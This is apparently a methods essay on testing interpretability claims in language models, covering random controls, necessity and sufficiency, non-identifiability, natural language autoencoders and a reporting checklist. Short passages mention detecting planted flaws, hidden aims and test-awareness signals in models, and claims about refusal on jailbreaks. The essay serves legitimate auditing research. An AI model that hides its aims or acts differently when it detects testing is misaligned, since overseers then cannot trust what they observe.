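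### Matched random controls

A matched random control repeats the intervention on randomly chosen features that are not part of the hypothesis. The random set should have the same number of features in the same layers as the original set, and the edit should change the activations by the same amount.

Suppose a model answers 90% of 200 prompts correctly. Ablating 12 features that supposedly carry the answer lowers this to 50%, an effect of 40 points. Ablating 12 matched random features lowers it to 60%, an effect of 30 points. Only 10 of the 40 points are specific to the chosen features. If the two results are independent, the standard error of this 10-point difference is about 5 points, so the difference is uncertain.

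Random sets differ in their effects, so one is not enough. If k of n random sets have at least as large an effect as the chosen set, the p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1). With 99 random sets that all have smaller effects than the chosen set, the p-value is 0.01. With three random sets, it can't fall below 0.25 for a single prompt.

Ablating random features might look harmless just because the edit is small. Suppose the 12 chosen features each have an activation of 8 and the 12 random ones an activation of 2, with decoder vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. Ablating the chosen set then moves the model's activation vector by √12 × 8 ≈ 28, while ablating the random set moves it by only √12 × 2 ≈ 7. To avoid this problem, the random features can be drawn from those with similar activations on the same prompt.

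Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for one entity and amplified those for another in experiments on US states, books, products and paintings. As controls, they drew three random sets of features for each pair of entities, with the same number of features in each layer, from outside every group related to the task. They don't list the size of the edit among the properties they matched, but the random edits usually removed the original answer, so they were hardly too weak. The table shows the results when they edited all the groups at the default strength.

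| Task | Original answer gone, labelled groups | Original answer gone, random features | New answer appears, labelled groups | New answer appears, random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 92.8% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
| Books | 64.4% | 88.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Products | 64.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Paintings | 37.8% | 74.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

(The 4.6% is doubtful, because elsewhere the paper gives only 0.7% for the best of the three random sets after a search over steering factors.)

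In three of the four tasks, random features removed the original answer more often than the labelled groups did. Researchers who measured only suppression could have reported a 64% success rate on books without noticing that random features did better. Birardi and Paulo explain that any broad enough disruption can remove an answer, but producing a particular new one requires features that represent it. The evidence for their labels therefore comes from the second half of the table.

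A random control leaves open whether the chosen features work only because they have a lot of influence in the graph. Birardi and Paulo also selected the most influential features until their total influence matched that of the labelled groups. These sets produced the new answer for 4.2% of state pairs and 4.4% of book pairs. In a smaller test with Texas as the target, 22 hand-labelled features redirected the answer for 38 of 49 other states. Shuffling the labels among the same features reduced that number to zero.

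A control can also accidentally include part of the hypothesis being tested. In an earlier version of the Texas test, the influence-ranked sets kept the labels from the main method, which let the software pick out useful subsets. A set of 200 features succeeded for 82% of states. After Birardi and Paulo removed the labels and edited each set as a whole, the success rate fell to 2%. The correction also reduced the number of combinations the control could try, so the labels may not explain the whole drop.

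### A group that passes the random control

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example where a random control is not enough. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, answered two-choice questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong options by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. The result also held on rephrased questions and on ten new questions, where the drop was 24%.

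Replacing the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, even when the other question had a different correct option. The neurons' activations are nearly constant, with a typical magnitude of 2.53 and a typical deviation of only 0.12 between questions. Setting them to zero removes a steady signal that the model needs for this kind of question, and there is no sign that they carry anything about Paris or Stockholm. A claim about content therefore needs a control that replaces the activations with values the model produces for different content.

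Lamsiyah and colleagues list further controls for feature edits. A null edit, which should change nothing, checks the code. Measuring other behaviours shows whether the edit did more than the researchers intended.

### Necessity, sufficiency and stability together

A rule called triangulation combines these tests. Researchers accept a proposed mechanism only if all three of these conditions hold:

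- Necessity: removing it weakens the behaviour more than matched controls do.
- Sufficiency: inserting its activations from another run brings the behaviour with them.
- Stability: both results hold across the paraphrases, tasks and models that the claim covers.

The neurons in the capital-city test would pass the necessity test and look stable, but they fail the sufficiency test. If a mechanism has a backup, the necessity test has to disable the backup too, or the rule will reject a mechanism the model uses.

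Yavuz's other experiment shows why stability also matters. It used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question whose answer was the intermediate step. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer to the final one ("Simba" to "Scar" in the example) on 10 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B, whereas patching random neurons never did.

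In Yavuz's experiments, the effects carried over to rephrasings of the same question but were much weaker on other two-step questions. The evidence supports a claim about how a model answers one question, not about two-step reasoning in general. Inserting activations from an unrelated two-step question also lowered the logit difference by 85% to 92%, so much of the effect comes from disrupting the right answer. Yavuz selected separate groups of neurons for patching and for zero ablation, so these results don't show that any one group is both necessary and sufficient.

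How much stability to require depends on the claim. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature for a grammatical distinction should survive a change of words, whereas a feature for a particular word need not. Other languages are a demanding test for a claim about grammar in general. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether mechanisms isolated within single languages transfer to others, and reports consistent transfer for three grammatical constructions in four models. Separately trained models don't share neurons, so testing a claim on another model usually means repeating the whole selection procedure there, as Yavuz did.

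Birardi and Paulo's figures allow a simple test of whether a combination of groups chosen on one task also works on others. Their headline results depend on the search, described earlier, over seven combinations and many steering factors. On US states, the best single combination was the state and the capital, without the city. The test is to use the equivalent combination on the other tasks, with no search.

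| Task | Best of seven combinations, with search | Combination chosen on US states, no search | Random features, best of three sets, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| US states | 72.8% | 43.6% | 0.7% |
| Books | 77.8% | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| Products | 41.7% | 34.1% | 7.6% |
| Paintings | 18.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The method still works well on books and products, even though the random features benefited from a search, but its effect disappears on paintings. These results make the evidence for the first three tasks more convincing than the headline figures alone would, and the evidence for paintings very weak.

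Measures of success also need to be tested against controls. Birardi and Paulo had planned to measure success by how often the new answer's score rose above its normal level at any point in the generated text. In one class of outcomes on US states, this happened for 92% of labelled edits and 29% of random ones. On books the figures were 92% and 89%, so they demoted the measure.

Their evidence on paraphrases is less clear. They report that graphs from different phrasings share features, with an average overlap of 0.465 for US states (1 would mean identical sets of features). But they compared 1,225 pairs, which is the number of pairs that 50 states can form. The figure therefore seems to measure how much graphs for different states overlap, not whether one state's features stay the same when the prompt is reworded.

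### Which claims an intervention supports

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to name the exact quantity they want to know (the estimand) and then work out which explanations would give the same results in all the experiments they ran. They call such a set of explanations an equivalence class. Researchers can identify the class from the evidence, but they can't tell which explanation in it is correct. In the paper's refusal example, an intervention supports only the claim that the activations affect refusal on the tested prompts. The table lists what stronger claims require.

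| Claim | What it takes to support it |
|---|---|
| On this prompt, the model would not have refused without these activations | A counterfactual for that prompt, with a statement of what stays fixed |
| This is the mechanism of refusal | Tests that rule out other mechanisms of a stated kind |
| The effect will hold on new jailbreaks | Tests on them, or an assumption about what they share with the tested prompts |
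| The model represents harmfulness along this direction | Evidence that the direction affects that concept specifically and keeps doing so in new settings |

Joshi and colleagues treat necessity as a counterfactual claim, which an average effect over many prompts can't establish. Ablating the activations on a single prompt comes closer to establishing it, but the result depends on whether attention and any backup components can respond to the ablation. Researchers who claim necessity should therefore report which of these could respond.

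In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about 53% used wording that could suggest stronger evidence than the method provides. Most of these were one step too strong, such as calling a set of components "the circuit" when patching had shown only that it had an effect.

The 53% is a rough figure. A language model made the main annotations, and seven models that repeated the work agreed only moderately on how strong the claims were. Reading common phrases more leniently lowers the figure to 47%. The coding rules also count "encodes" among the strongest claims, although the paper's own checklist treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. Joshi and colleagues warn against using the figure as evidence that the underlying findings are wrong.

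### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Causal abstraction tests an explanation by writing it as a simple algorithm and matching each of the algorithm's variables to a part of the network. The researcher then replaces the value of a variable, and the activity of the matching part of the network, with what each would be on a different input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the algorithm and the network then give the same output.

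Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes S = x + y and then adds z. The main input is (1, 2, 3) and the other input is (4, 5, 7). S is 9 on the other input, so swapping that value into the algorithm's run on the main input gives 9 + 3 = 12. If patching the part of the network matched to S also gives 12, the hypothesis passes. A rival algorithm that first computes T = y + z and then adds x would output 1 + 12 = 13 when T is swapped.

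Both algorithms can pass perfectly even if the network never computes either partial sum. Suppose the network copies the three numbers into three hidden units and adds them all at once. Patching the first two units gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, and patching the last two gives 1 + 5 + 7 = 13. Each algorithm matches the network on these swaps and on every other possible swap.

This problem is called non-identifiability. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* enumerated the candidate explanations of small networks and found non-identifiability at every stage. Besides the multiple circuits and algorithms mentioned earlier, one circuit could have several valid interpretations, and one algorithm could match several subspaces of the network equally well.

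Yavuz looked for a similar effect in language models by testing all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. Some of the questions where the full group changed the model's preference had two subsets, with no neuron in common, that could each change it alone: 3 of 10 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

This need not mean that the models contain rival circuits. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the logit difference by 0.5. If the difference is 2, any five neurons reverse it, and the group contains two separate sets of five. If the difference is 4, reversing it takes nine neurons, so the group cannot contain two separate sets. Yavuz found separate subsets more often when the model was less confident, in 13 of 15 cases with a difference below 4 and in 4 of 13 cases above it. Many small contributions to one sum would explain that pattern, and the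 neurons' effects were roughly additive.

One reply to non-identifiability is to use more kinds of test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) considers a model with two parallel pathways, A and B, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour. A circuit containing only one of them is perfectly faithful. The paper shows that also requiring the circuit to match the model when single components are removed leaves only one answer:

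| | Nothing removed | A removed | B removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Works | Works | Works |
| Circuit with A only | Works | Fails | Works |
| Circuit with B only | Works | Works | Fails |
| Circuit with both | Works | Works | Works |

This doesn't solve every case. In the addition example, both algorithms also fit the results of swapping one unit at a time.

The differences between faithful circuits may not matter for some purposes. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the required precision depends on the use. Finding the right subspace may be enough for steering, while editing a single fact requires the individual element. Two circuits with different components might also carry out the same computation, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested this for the alternative circuits it found and reports that they were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers should therefore check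 whether alternative circuits make different predictions instead of assuming that the choice between them is harmless.

### Whether an explanation needs an intervention

Interventions take a lot of work, which makes easier methods attractive. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in 2026, describe activations in English. One modified copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and another turns the description back into an activation. Training rewards descriptions that let the second copy recover the original activation. In three Claude models, the reconstructions captured about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

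Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that an explanation can score well on reconstructing an activation without being true. For example, a description might link a state to words like "sorry" and also identify it as the model deciding to soften bad news. The link to "sorry" may be enough to recover the activation, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score. An intervention can test that claim, because suppressing the state should make the model blunter if the claim is true.

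The NLA developers' tests fit this argument. Removing true statements about the input text from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing false ones. But removing false statements related to the text also did more harm than removing unrelated ones, which suggests that the score depends on how close a statement is to the text rather than on whether it is true. The tests covered only statements about the text, not statements about what the model was doing with it.

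Šekrst and Geld admit that interventions have limits too. Interventions don't scale to millions of features, and the features in an attribution graph belong to the transcoder rather than the language model itself. Šekrst and Geld also accept that NLAs are useful for suggesting hypotheses, and that the NLAs' developers checked their case studies by other methods. In one case study, the developers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme and steered the model with the resulting difference in activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. Šekrst and Geld propose making such edits a routine check.

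A successful edit may not show which label fits a state. Šekrst and Geld object that when steering changes a signal the NLA describes as awareness of being tested, the state might only track how artificial the prompt looks. The same objection applies to the Texas features and to any other labelled feature. An intervention can distinguish between two labels only if they imply different results.

Others argue that useful prediction can be enough. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and others argued in 2025 that researchers should choose measurable tasks that bear on their real goal and judge methods by their success on those tasks. Work with NLAs provides some support for this. Without seeing the training data, an auditing agent with access to an NLA found the cause of a flaw that researchers had planted in a model. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that a feature can remain useful for control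 even if its mechanistic interpretation fails.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a chosen task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would fail elsewhere. They cite classifiers that stopped working on new kinds of data and edits to models' facts that failed when the prompts were paraphrased. Šekrst and Geld add that researchers know the right answer for flaws they planted, but not for hidden aims in a deployed model, so nobody can measure how often the descriptions are wrong there.

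The reply is reasonable, but the result of an intervention may not generalize either, as Yavuz's two-step questions show. Prediction seems to be enough when the aim is to predict, the new cases resemble the tested ones, and someone keeps measuring the errors. It isn't enough for deciding how to change a model. In the leftover pills case, removing some groups of neurons had the opposite effect from what their correlations suggested.

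### A reporting checklist

| What to report | What a reader can't conclude without it |
|---|---|
| The exact claim, the model, and the prompts it covers | What result would count against it |
| The prediction, written down before the run, with a direction and a size | That the result tested the claim |
| The replacement value, layers, steering factor, and whether attention was frozen | That another group could repeat the test, or that it reached the base model |
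| Many random sets matched for number, layers and size of edit | That the effect is specific to the chosen components |
| A control with natural values for different content | That the components carry the stated content |
| Tests of necessity and sufficiency on the same components | That the components are both needed and enough |
| The number of components, settings and hypotheses tried | That the result isn't a false discovery from repeated searching |
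| Results on unused prompts, tasks and models, failures included | That the claim holds beyond the cases that suggested it |
| Other explanations that passed the same tests | That this is the only mechanism that fits |
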